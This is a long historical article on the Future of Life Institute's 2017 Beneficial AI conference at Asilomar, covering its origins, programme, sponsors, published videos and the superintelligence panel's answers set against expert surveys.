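# The recorded panels of the 2017 Beneficial AI conference at Asilomar

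## The Asilomar meeting and the state of AI in January 2017

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, hosted the Beneficial AI 2017 conference from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference ground on the coast of California. AI researchers, technology executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers attended. The participants settled on 23 principles for the development of AI, and FLI later published video of many of the sessions. The best known is a nine-person panel on superintelligence that included Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of the AI laboratory DeepMind, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

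Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Nobody had built either by January 2017.

### FLI and the Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. Its founders include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and Viktoriya Krakovna of DeepMind, according to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical study of the Asilomar principles. In January 2015, FLI held a closed conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, partly funded by Tallinn. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

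The 2017 meeting was a sequel to one held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, two years earlier. The sessions there had covered economics, the creation of human-level AI, law and ethics, and the "intelligence explosion", the idea that computers might one day design computers more intelligent than themselves. Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, gave the talks on the intelligence explosion, and all four sat on the superintelligence panel at Asilomar. At least seven of the nine panellists had been in San Juan, so most of the panel had already heard these arguments.

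The San Juan meeting produced an open letter and a research fund. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), states that "There is now a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily", adds that its impact on society will probably grow, and calls for research on how to gain AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls. The wording was deliberately mild because Tegmark wanted a position that both people who feared superintelligence and people like Oren Etzioni could accept. Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought one-sided press coverage of the dangers was harming the field's reputation. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that over 70 researchers had signed by 11 January 2015. FLI's site now lists 11,251 signatures.

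The fund began with a $10 million gift from Musk. Nearly 300 applicants responded to FLI's call for proposals. The Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, judged that the $6 million on offer would not cover all the good proposals and added $1,186,000 (GiveWell, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). Thirty-seven projects received grants, and many of the people running them came to Asilomar in 2017 to report on their work.

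### Why Asilomar

Scientists already associated Asilomar with an earlier meeting on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species. In July 1974 a group around the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop experiments with it until someone had assessed the hazards. Researchers universally observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar for four days, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, to decide whether to lift it. They concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued such guidelines the following year. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes these events.

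AI researchers had met at Asilomar once before. In February 2009 the field's main scholarly association, the AAAI, held a meeting there on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they chose Asilomar mostly because it was a fabulous place to think, but also for its symbolism. They added that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI was progressing so slowly that its own practitioners called the pace somewhat disappointing. Their panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, and it suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

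Neither the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) nor the conference page, Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), explains why FLI chose Asilomar. The echo of 1975 was almost certainly deliberate, though, since Eric Horvitz and Selman both sat on the 2017 organising committee.

Blue and Hogan criticise the 2017 meeting for echoing the one in 1975. They see it as one more use of an "Asilomar model", in which invited experts write the principles for their own technology before legislators or the public have had a say. On their reading, FLI used it to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should weigh heavily now, and to strengthen industry's hold on AI governance. The criticism fits the guest list better than it fits the parallel with 1975. The biologists had halted particular experiments, and their guidelines went to an agency that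 could withhold funding from laboratories. The 2017 meeting followed no such halt in AI research, and no agency was waiting for its 23 principles. Selman had pointed out part of this difference in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his San Juan talk. He noted that the DNA experiments carried immediate risks and that physical containment went a long way towards dealing with them, but he found "no consensus on what should be done" about human-level AI.

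### The programme

The week began with a workshop for the grant-holders, from the evening of 3 January to the afternoon of the 5th. They spoke about value learning (getting a machine to work out what people want), verification (proving that a program will behave as specified), control, governance and education. One panel discussed the question "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?" Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is fast if it takes days and slow if it takes years. Another panel, a "red team" that included Dario Amodei of OpenAI and the safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, discussed what could go wrong with AGI.

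The main conference opened with a reception on Thursday 5 January and ended at lunch on Sunday. Friday morning was for keynote talks, and the afternoon sessions were on economics, specifically how automation could make people richer without leaving them short of income or purpose. Saturday morning covered whether and when human-level AI would come and what obstacles remained. Saturday afternoon was about superintelligence, with talks by Bostrom, Tallinn and Shane Legg of DeepMind, followed by the nine-person panel and then a panel of six on technical safety research. Sunday morning covered law, policy and ethics. Breakout sessions after lunch on Friday and Saturday gave small groups time to debate the draft principles.

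One blogger who attended thought the order of subjects was shrewd. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* describes an afternoon on superintelligence placed between respectable subjects, so that a sceptical professor could say he had come to hear about unemployment. The blogger called the conference in part "a coming-out party for AI safety research". The audience warmly applauded a speaker who urged researchers to stop treating the subject as taboo. The speaker told of a postdoc who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else.

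Bostrom called his Saturday talk *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*. The control problem is how to make a very capable AI system do what its makers intend. The governance problem is how companies and states should decide who builds such systems, how fast and for whom. The two interact because safety work takes time. A developer with a comfortable lead over the next one has time to be careful, but if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to reach it would gain a great deal, both have a reason to skip safety tests. Slate Star Codex reported that some of the political scientists and lawyers at the conference worried about such an arms race.

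### Who came and who paid

The caption to the group photo on Conn's page and a list of people who missed the photo contain just under 160 names in total. The names are not quite complete, since Hassabis spoke on two panels but is on neither list. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, which must be a mistake.

The heads or founders of several leading laboratories attended, including Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Larry Page and Eric Schmidt came from Google, Yann LeCun from Facebook and Andrew Ng from the Chinese company Baidu. Guests from outside the field included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the director of the American Civil Liberties Union and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who is in the photograph. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, told Gizmodo that this was standard-setting "in a field that has no cohesive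 identity", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*. Most guests were American or European. According to Slate Star Codex, people realised that they had few contacts among Chinese or Russian AI scientists, who would matter in any effort to head off an arms race.

The sponsors were Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines. Musk and Tallinn therefore helped pay for the event at which they sat on the most prominent panel. Russell, Selman and Bostrom held grants from the fund that Musk had started, and Russell and Selman were also on the organising committee. In all, five of the nine panellists had ties to the host, FLI, and Tegmark of FLI moderated. These ties do not show that anyone slanted an answer, but the panel was not a representative sample of AI researchers,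 so agreement among its members is weaker evidence about the field than it would be if FLI had chosen researchers at random.

### AI as the participants knew it

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was on attendees' minds. In March 2016 it had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In late December and early January, an improved version played top professionals online under a pseudonym and won all sixty games. DeepMind revealed that the player was AlphaGo on 4 January, the first full day of the workshop. The program was winning with moves that human masters had long dismissed as bad. Slate Star Codex quotes the Chinese champion Ke Jie as concluding that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". DeepMind employed a Go master to help explain AlphaGo's decisions to the company's programmers.

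AlphaGo relied on deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on a great deal of data. Selman's slides help explain why the mood had changed since 2009. Machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)", so older techniques for planning and reasoning, which had assumed that perceptual input would be supplied, could now use real sights and sounds. He reported a change of sentiment in "a good fraction" of AI researchers. This was his impression and not a survey, but he was well placed to judge and had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. His list of open problems included the common sense that machines still lacked, which he illustrated with a question: if a large ball crashes through a table because it was made of Styrofoam, what was made of Styrofoam?

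Large language models did not yet exist. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind those models, in June 2017, five months after the conference. The safety research that impressed people at Asilomar dealt with machines trained to maximize a reward, as AlphaGo was trained to win at Go. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers people's goals from their behavior. A related idea was to make the machine uncertain of its own goal. It might then let a human switch it off, because the human may understand human values better than it does. Slate Star Codex reported that some technical people thought this was possible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up.

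The institutions were also young. OpenAI, co-chaired by Musk and Altman, was one year old. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had announced the Partnership on AI, a forum, in September 2016. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who spoke at both FLI conferences, later recalled how recently her colleagues had begun to think about the social effects of AI. At first, she said in the Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), their attitude was that "somebody else will think about this".

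Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote after San Juan, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that most experts and surveys put human-level AI at least decades away, and possibly centuries. According to Futurism's *What is AI?*, most of the AI researchers in San Juan guessed that it would come before 2060. The two statements are compatible, since 2060 was 45 years off. But people who accept an invitation to a conference on the future of AI probably expect more of AI than their colleagues do.

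### What "consensus" can mean

In *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that it wanted the conference to find "the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". FLI was wise to include the qualification "should it exist". People have since spoken of a consensus at Asilomar, but "consensus" can mean that everyone on a stage gave the same answer aloud, that most people in a survey supported a statement, or that many people signed a public text.

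An answer on stage is the easiest of these to misread. Each speaker has heard the others and knows that the audience, and perhaps a camera, is listening. Speakers also hedge, using words, conditions or jokes that weaken their commitment to a statement, and people who quote the statement later usually drop the hedge first. According to the Slate Star Codex account, the conference did a great job of making everyone believe that everyone valued alignment research, "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

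Survey respondents, unlike panelists, don't answer in front of an audience. FLI polled the participants on each version of each principle and kept only the versions with at least 90% support. The results are evidence of how many participants would accept a given wording, but they don't show how much participants cared about it or whether they all took it to mean the same thing.

By 31 January over 1,500 people had signed the principles, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). That was about ten times the number who had attended. Each signature covered the whole text, so the count does not show which signatories had doubts about particular principles. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and agreed with the principle that warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits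 of AI. But he told the Future of Life Institute that "this principle bothers me", because it seemed to him to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, an idea he thought distracted from job losses and terrorism.

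## Which sessions were published on video, and how they were chosen

People who were not at Asilomar know the panels from videos that FLI edited and put on YouTube. FLI had already chosen the guests, decided who would sit together on stage and promised speakers a say over publication. These decisions affect what the videos can show about opinion in 2017.

### From the guest list to the stage

FLI invited people from other fields as well as AI experts. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, told the organisers he was totally unqualified, but they assured him they wanted people from diverse fields. He shared a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of Ethereum (a cryptocurrency platform) and a UN chemical weapons inspector. Many of the AI researchers who came had publicly doubted superintelligence, so FLI could have put sceptics on stage.

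The eight panels of the main conference had room for only 48 of the roughly 160 guests, and Hassabis sat on two panels. Conn lists the panellists but doesn't explain how FLI picked them. Etzioni and LeCun were on the Saturday morning panel, which discussed whether human-level AI would happen at all. The nine people on the afternoon panel were given a question that assumed it would: "If we succeed in building human-level AGI, then what are likely outcomes?" Neither Etzioni nor LeCun was on that panel, which makes its agreement a little less impressive. The technical safety panel that followed had six members, two of them from FLI itself (Krakovna and Richard Mallah).

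David Chalmers, one of the nine panellists, calls the superintelligence panel "very male and very crowded" in *conversations, debates, and panels*, an annotated list of his own recorded appearances, and adds that "Despite the cast, it didn't really work." All nine were men. The crowding matters more for anyone using the film as evidence, because three talks and two panels had to fit into three hours that afternoon, which left each panellist only a few minutes. A panellist who never mentioned some danger or doubt may have run out of time.

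### The FrieNDA

The conference's confidentiality rule was called the FrieNDA, a pun on "friend" and "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). In October 2008, Rands in Repose's *Slightly more than a hearty handshake* had already proposed a "FriendDA", a non-binding agreement with no legal protection, for telling a friend about a business idea over a beer. FLI's rule was also informal. Conn's version was "we are only posting videos and slides below with approval of the speaker". Conn added that "It looks like we'll be posting almost everything" and asked readers for patience while FLI finished editing and uploading.

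FLI had used a similar rule in San Juan. The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) calls it "Chatham House Rules" and says it was meant to encourage candid discussion. FLI's promise to share nothing without permission was stricter than the usual Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it. Most of the San Juan speakers posted their talks anyway, so guests who returned in 2017 had some reason to expect publication.

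Alexander wrote that conference policy at Asilomar also discouraged the audience from giving "any kind of blow-by-blow description of who said what", so that people would not worry about how others might report their words. He therefore published general impressions and left out nearly all the names. Although he admired the moderator of his discussion table, he identified that person only as a Harvard philosophy professor, and readers tried to guess the name in the comments.

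This policy makes the videos more important than conference videos usually are. When an ordinary meeting isn't recorded, historians can still use a journalist's notes. But guests at Asilomar who followed the policy wrote nothing linking a remark to a name, so nobody can now check who said what in most of the unfilmed sessions.

### What FLI posted

The table counts the entries on Conn's schedule as it stood in September 2026.

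| Part of the programme | Sessions listed | With a video link | With slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conference, panels | 8 | 8 | none |
| Main conference, named talks | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Workshop, panels | 8 | 0 | none |
| Workshop, talks | 33 | 0 | 26 |

The table leaves out Tegmark's welcome and a conversation with Kahneman about happiness, both of which have video links. One line for talks on Friday afternoon is blank, so there may have been a few more talks than the 14 named.

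The workshop panels missing from the published videos are a loss. Amodei and Yudkowsky shared the "red-team" panel with Eric Drexler of MIT, Jan Leike of Oxford and DeepMind, and Percy Liang of Stanford. The panel on the speed of takeoff had seven members. A third panel discussed the question "Will we ever build human-level AI?", a fourth covered prediction, and a fifth covered training new safety researchers. The other three were about future directions in particular areas of technical research.

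The workshop programme names 35 speakers, and 24 of them have no named place in the main conference. The 24 include all but one of the five people on the red team, the exception being Amodei. They also include Paul Christiano of OpenAI, Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, and Owain Evans of Oxford. The films therefore favour heads of laboratories and well-known professors over people who worked on AI safety every day. For instance, the public can watch nine prominent people discuss the speed of takeoff along with several other questions, but has no recording of the seven-person panel specifically on that question. Selman was on both panels.

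In the main conference, two talks have neither a video link nor slides. Legg gave one of them, at the start of the superintelligence session. Heather Roff-Perkins, an Oxford researcher who worked on autonomous weapons, gave the other on Sunday. Both also sat on panels that FLI did post, so viewers can watch them answer questions but cannot see the arguments they had prepared. (The schedule has a further video link beside the title of the whole superintelligence session, and it is just possible that Legg's talk is in that film.)

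### What a missing link means

A session may lack a video link because nobody filmed it, the recording failed, someone objected, or FLI never got round to uploading it. A missing link alone is not enough to establish which.

The best guess is that FLI did not film the workshop or never planned to publish the footage. None of the workshop's panels or talks has a video, whereas refusals by individual speakers would have left only some of them missing. Eleven of the workshop speakers also appeared on main-conference panels that FLI posted, and most workshop speakers let FLI publish their slides.

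FLI's next conference supports this guess. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) repeats the FrieNDA sentence almost word for word and then states that there are no videos from the workshop. For that year's main conference, 13 of the 14 panels and debates have a video link. The exception is a four-way debate about the best scenario for the arrival of AGI. A refusal could explain this single gap, but so could a broken camera.

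The 2017 gaps for Legg and Roff-Perkins are similarly isolated. If FLI kept to its rule, both approved the films of their panels, and Roff-Perkins also approved the slides of her workshop talk. In that case, neither objected to publication in general, but either could have had a reason to withhold a particular talk.

There are no videos of the small-group discussions of the draft principles either. Alexander heard from his girlfriend that some tables "did everything short of come to blows", while his own table calmly reached what seemed to him the obviously correct answer. Her remark is no doubt exaggerated, but it suggests that some of the sharpest disagreement at Asilomar took place outside the published panels.

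### Speaking with a veto

Conn's rule mentions "the speaker" in the singular, and it is unclear how FLI applied it to a panel. One unhappy panellist might have been able to block the film, or only to have a remark cut. All eight panels went online. If a single objection were enough to stop a film and each of the 48 panellists had an independent 5% chance of objecting, the probability of losing no film would be 0.95 to the power of 48, or about 8.5%. With a 1% chance, it would be about 62%. These figures are rough because panellists do not decide independently. Still, either very few people objected or FLI met their objections by editing. Conn mentions editing but does not describe any cuts, so nobody can tell from the published films whether a remark is missing.

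The approval rule probably mattered more for what people were willing to say. Speakers can be frank if they can withhold the recording, because a careless remark need not be published, but those who expect it to appear will choose their words for employers, journalists and rivals as well as for the audience in the hall.

On a panel, the second pressure was probably the stronger one, because anyone who withheld approval risked spoiling the video for eight colleagues, and people would have noticed. The veto was more useful to someone giving a talk alone, who could withhold the recording without affecting anybody else. The panels are therefore safer to read as public statements than as private opinions that happened to be published. Speakers may have joked or answered vaguely to be polite on camera, and a firm answer may have been one their organisation was happy to have on record.

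The films can also include audience members who are not listed as panellists. LeCun was not on the technical safety panel, but the film includes an exchange between him and the panellists 22 minutes in, according to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017). He presumably spoke from the floor.

### The release

The videos came out over about five weeks, and the superintelligence panel was among the first. Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster who was one of its nine panelists, has a page for it on his website, *Superintelligence* (2017), dated 30 January. On 31 January the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was directing readers to the conference videos. On 2 February the Future of Life Institute sent a newsletter with a "sampling" of five videos and promised many more in the coming days. The five were the superintelligence panel and talks by Bostrom, Bengio, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson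 and the law scholar Matt Scherer.

By mid-February, the technical safety panel and talks by Russell and LeCun were online, and MIRI linked to all three. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered the videos on a single page dated 21 February. On 7 March, it announced in its *FLI February, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that "nearly all" of its Asilomar videos were on YouTube. This could refer to everything FLI had filmed or only to what it intended to publish.

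In the first days of February, viewers could watch only one of the eight panels, the one with the most famous guests. The video's title also emphasised the guests. *Highlights of Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), a viewer's list of 19 February, gives the title as "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction? | Elon Musk & Other Great Minds". "Science or fiction?" was the schedule's heading for the whole afternoon. The panellists' question was what would follow if people succeeded in building AGI, but a viewer who went by the title would have expected a debate on whether superintelligence was possible.

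### Slides as a check on the films

The surviving slides are useful because they show what speakers planned to argue before hearing the rest of the conference, and because FLI's video editors did not work on them. For the workshop talks, they are the only first-hand record on the schedule.

FLI's newsletter described the film of Bostrom's talk, for example, as being about the likely outcomes of human-level AI and the problems of governing it. His slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (2017), are much more specific. Much of the material is about openness, meaning how freely developers should share their science, code and training data. Bostrom suggested that openness shortens the top developer's lead, from perhaps a couple of years when little is shared to a few months when a lot is, and to zero in the limiting case. A shorter lead makes it harder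 for a small group to monopolise the benefits.

But Bostrom then listed conditions under which having no lead would be disastrous. Safety might take significant extra work after the AI was finished, a safe system might at first perform much worse than an unsafe one, or technology might reach a point where any small, competent group could destroy the world. He recommended "openness for now", together with preparations for leading groups to cooperate and to withhold science and algorithms until sharing was safe. The estimates of the lead have question marks on the slides, so a viewer can tell that Bostrom planned this hedge before the talk.

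Slides can also preserve a little of an unfilmed discussion. Four grant-holders sat together on a workshop panel on Thursday. Krakovna's talk the next day summarised the grant-holders' work, and its slides, Krakovna (2017), compare the four's approaches to data unlike anything a system has seen before. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University would add a second algorithm to detect when the first is extrapolating, or guessing beyond its experience. Fuxin Li, also of Oregon State, would never extrapolate and would test whether each piece of data is normal or designed to fool the system. Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago recommended assuming the worst case that fits past observations. According to Liang, a system can predict well without assuming where its test data comes from. The slides give these positions in Krakovna's words and don't record how the four responded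 to one another.

### The archive in 2026

Conn's schedule is still on FLI's website and is the best place to start, because it lists the links next to the names and questions of each session. *BAI Videos* (Conn, 2017) was supposed to hold all the films, but in August 2026 its text consisted only of the heading "Videos from the Beneficial AI Conference", with no list of titles or speakers. Any films on that page are in embedded players, which a search engine or a text archive may miss. The recordings are on FLI's YouTube channel, though some of the films linked from the schedule may no longer play.

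## The superintelligence panel on whether it will happen

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who chaired the nine-person panel, opened it on the afternoon of Saturday 7 January with a quick round of questions that each panellist had to answer with "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". Conn lists two official questions for the panel, one about the likely outcomes of human-level AI and the other "What would we like to happen?" Both assume that such AI has been built, but Tegmark first asked whether superintelligence was possible at all and whether it would happen. This opening round fills the first three minutes of the film, as Pepping (2017) noted in *AI SUPERINTELLIGENCE* a few days after its release.

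### The nine panellists

Four of the nine panelists worked on AI for a living. Russell and Selman were professors of computer science, and Hassabis ran DeepMind. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the author of *The Singularity Is Near*, worked on machine learning at Google as a director of engineering. Bostrom and David Chalmers of New York University were philosophers. Harris, the podcaster, had degrees in philosophy and neuroscience. Musk and Jaan Tallinn came from technology companies.

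Several panelists had been thinking about superintelligence for years. Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Musk had recommended it on Twitter that August, adding that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". Chalmers's list of recordings, *conversations, debates, and panels*, includes a 1996 Australian television programme in which he described the key idea of the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, before he had heard the term.

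At a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018, Etzioni complained that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not the researchers working on AI, as Metz (2018) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, a New York Times article. That describes Bostrom, Chalmers and Harris well enough, but not Russell, who had been arguing in print that AI might be an existential risk. Hassabis is a different case, because in 2018 he still thought Musk's views extreme. Etzioni was talking about whether to worry, though, while Tegmark opened the panel by asking only whether superintelligence could and would arrive, so people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on both questions.

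### The answers

The panellists passed a microphone down the line to answer the first question, whether superintelligence was possible. Metz writes that each said "Yes" until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No", and the small auditorium laughed. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*, the fullest description of the round, also reports that all nine considered superintelligence possible.

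Answering yes to whether superintelligence will happen commits a speaker to rather little. In Marketing AI Institute's reconstruction of the reasoning, intelligence is an engineering problem and processing power has no physical limit, so a machine could pass the human level given enough time and might then quickly improve itself. The claim about processing power is stronger than it needs to be, because the argument works as long as the human brain is not already the best thinking device that physics allows. To sincerely answer no, a panellist would have had to believe either that the brain is already the best possible, or that brains do something no machine could ever do.

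Answering "yes" to "Will it actually happen?" also assumes that people will keep trying to build such a machine, that they will succeed, and that nothing will stop them first. Marketing AI Institute reports that everyone said "yes" without hesitation except Bostrom, who said "probably", and Musk, who was "clearly joking". Harris added that he could see only a catastrophe or some other world-changing event preventing it.

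| Panellist | Is it possible? | Will it actually happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Bart Selman | Yes | Yes |
| David Chalmers | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk | "No", as a joke, according to Metz | A joke, according to Marketing AI Institute |
| Jaan Tallinn | Yes | Yes |
| Nick Bostrom | Yes | "Probably" |
| Ray Kurzweil | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes |
| Sam Harris | Yes | Yes, unless a catastrophe or similar event prevents it |
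| Demis Hassabis | Yes | Yes |

The names follow the order of FLI's schedule, which may not be the order in which people spoke. Neither account quotes the other six panellists individually, so the plain yeses are based on general statements that everyone said yes. Big Think, a website that also reported on the panel, wrote more cautiously that "most" participants agreed superintelligence would come.

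Accounts differ on which question prompted Musk's joke. Metz links it to the first and Marketing AI Institute to the second. The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn’t kill us* (2017) describes the second question and immediately afterwards mentions that Musk "pretended to disagree", but does not link the joke to either question. Metz's version is probably more reliable because it is the most specific, giving the word Musk used and mentioning the microphone and the laughter, although Metz was writing 17 months after the event. Musk may also have made the joke twice, in which case both accounts are right.

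There may have been a third question. Nine people answering two questions give 18 answers, and three minutes would allow ten seconds for each, which is more than a "yes" needs. An obvious candidate is whether the panellists wanted superintelligence. The second half of the official question suggests this, and the Future of Life Institute's *superintelligence survey*, a public survey later run in connection with a book by Tegmark, included the question "Do you want there to be superintelligent AI". But this is guesswork, because none of the accounts of the panel mentions such a question or anybody's answer to it.

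### Three ways of hedging

Bostrom answered "probably", which could mean anything from 55% to 95%, so it is hard to know how much doubt he meant to express. He had spent more time than most putting numbers to the question. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, and the experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. Bostrom thought these medians put too little weight on late dates. Because he was used to working with such figures, he may have said "probably" with the same degree of belief as a panelist who said "yes".

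The answer "probably" is a hedge if the question was "Will it actually happen?" The Next Web, however, gives the second question as "is it likely AI will reach superintelligence". "Probably" is simply a yes to that question, and The Next Web reports that every panel member answered yes.

Harris hedged with a condition, which matters because the question had no deadline. If the chance of somebody building superintelligence is 1% in any given year and nothing ever interrupts the research, the chance that it happens is about 63% within a century and more than 99% within five centuries. So a panellist who thought it unlikely in his own lifetime could still honestly say yes. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that ends the research for good, the chance that superintelligence comes first is about 91%. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%, that falls to about 50%. Harris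 gave no figures, so his answer could mean near-certainty or something weaker than Bostrom's "probably".

Later researchers dealt with this by writing the exception into the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked when machines would outperform people at every task and told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents were then all answering the question that Harris had answered, without having to guess how likely a catastrophe was.

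Musk made a joke instead of giving a straight answer in the round. The Next Web suggests he was relieving the awkwardness of so much agreement. According to Metz, everyone in the room understood that he thought superintelligence both possible and very dangerous. He almost certainly counts as a yes. He came closer to a straight answer later in the session, when he said, in Metz's wording, "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending." Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* includes a partial transcript that words this slightly differently, with civilization "destroyed". Harris mentioned catastrophe as an exception to what he expected, while Musk presented it as one of two possible outcomes.

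The panelists who answered with a plain yes also differed in what they expected. According to Big Think, Kurzweil predicted that people would dismiss each advance, even human-level AI, as not really AI, and would realise only after the controversy had settled that "it's been around for a few years". Selman expected machines to pass human level in a number of areas, "but not in all at the same time", according to Marketing AI Institute. The conference defined superintelligence as being far ahead of humans in practically every field, so if Selman was right, people could argue for years about whether it had happened yet.

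### What the round could measure

Everyone after the first speaker had heard earlier answers, so the nine answers are weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be, although it is impossible to tell by how much. Tegmark offered "it's complicated" as a noncommittal answer. Nobody seems to have chosen it on these two questions, and Bostrom and Harris used their own words, which suggests that the panellists felt at least somewhat free to depart from the answers he offered.

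The format also left out probabilities and dates. In the opening round, the panellists said that superintelligence would come, which someone who expected it in 2300 could also have said. Nothing in that round supports the Trustless Computing Association's statement that they all agreed it "may be just years or a decade away".

The panellists also had a prior interest in the subject, which can skew the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how large this effect can be. At the start of an event at Harvard University, the median audience member put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%, roughly ten times the median of 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. The study attributes part of the gap to differences in wording and two years of AI progress. Its figures also don't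 carry over to Asilomar, because they concern the danger from AI rather than whether superintelligence will arrive.

A survey by Etzioni addresses the panel's question more directly. In March 2016 the AAAI, the scholarly association for AI, sent the anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results from 80 replies. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never".

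So one in four of these researchers privately gave an answer that nobody on stage gave in earnest. If FLI had drawn its nine panellists at random from the 80 who replied, the chance of getting nobody from the "never" group would have been about 6%. The panel's unanimity therefore owes something to who was on it. But three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence at some point, so the panel's yes was the majority view even in a survey by one of the idea's best-known sceptics.

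Russell answered both the panel's question and Etzioni's survey. He disclosed his survey answer, "more than 25 years", in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Etzioni that he wrote with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell objected that the survey had not asked about threats, and that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Their objection to Etzioni's conclusion was fair, but "inevitable" overstates the result, because fellows who thought superintelligence merely likely had no option for that. The panel's three options and the survey's four share the weakness that people with quite different beliefs end up giving the same answer.

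### What machine-learning researchers said in private

A larger survey from the same year avoided most of these problems. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers collected in May and June 2016. It was published in May 2017, so the results existed at the time of the panel but were not yet public. Three of its five authors, Katja Grace, Owain Evans and Dafoe, were at Asilomar.

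The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. It was confidential and took about 12 minutes. The invitation did not mention the subject, because researchers with strong views might otherwise have been keener to reply. A comparison of respondents with a random sample of non-respondents showed only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. This rules out some kinds of bias, but those who did not reply could still have held different opinions.

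It was a better sample of ordinary researchers than Müller and Bostrom had. Slate Star Codex praised it for not oversampling "experts at weird futurist conferences". Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, notes that only 29 of the 170 people who answered the earlier survey came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI.

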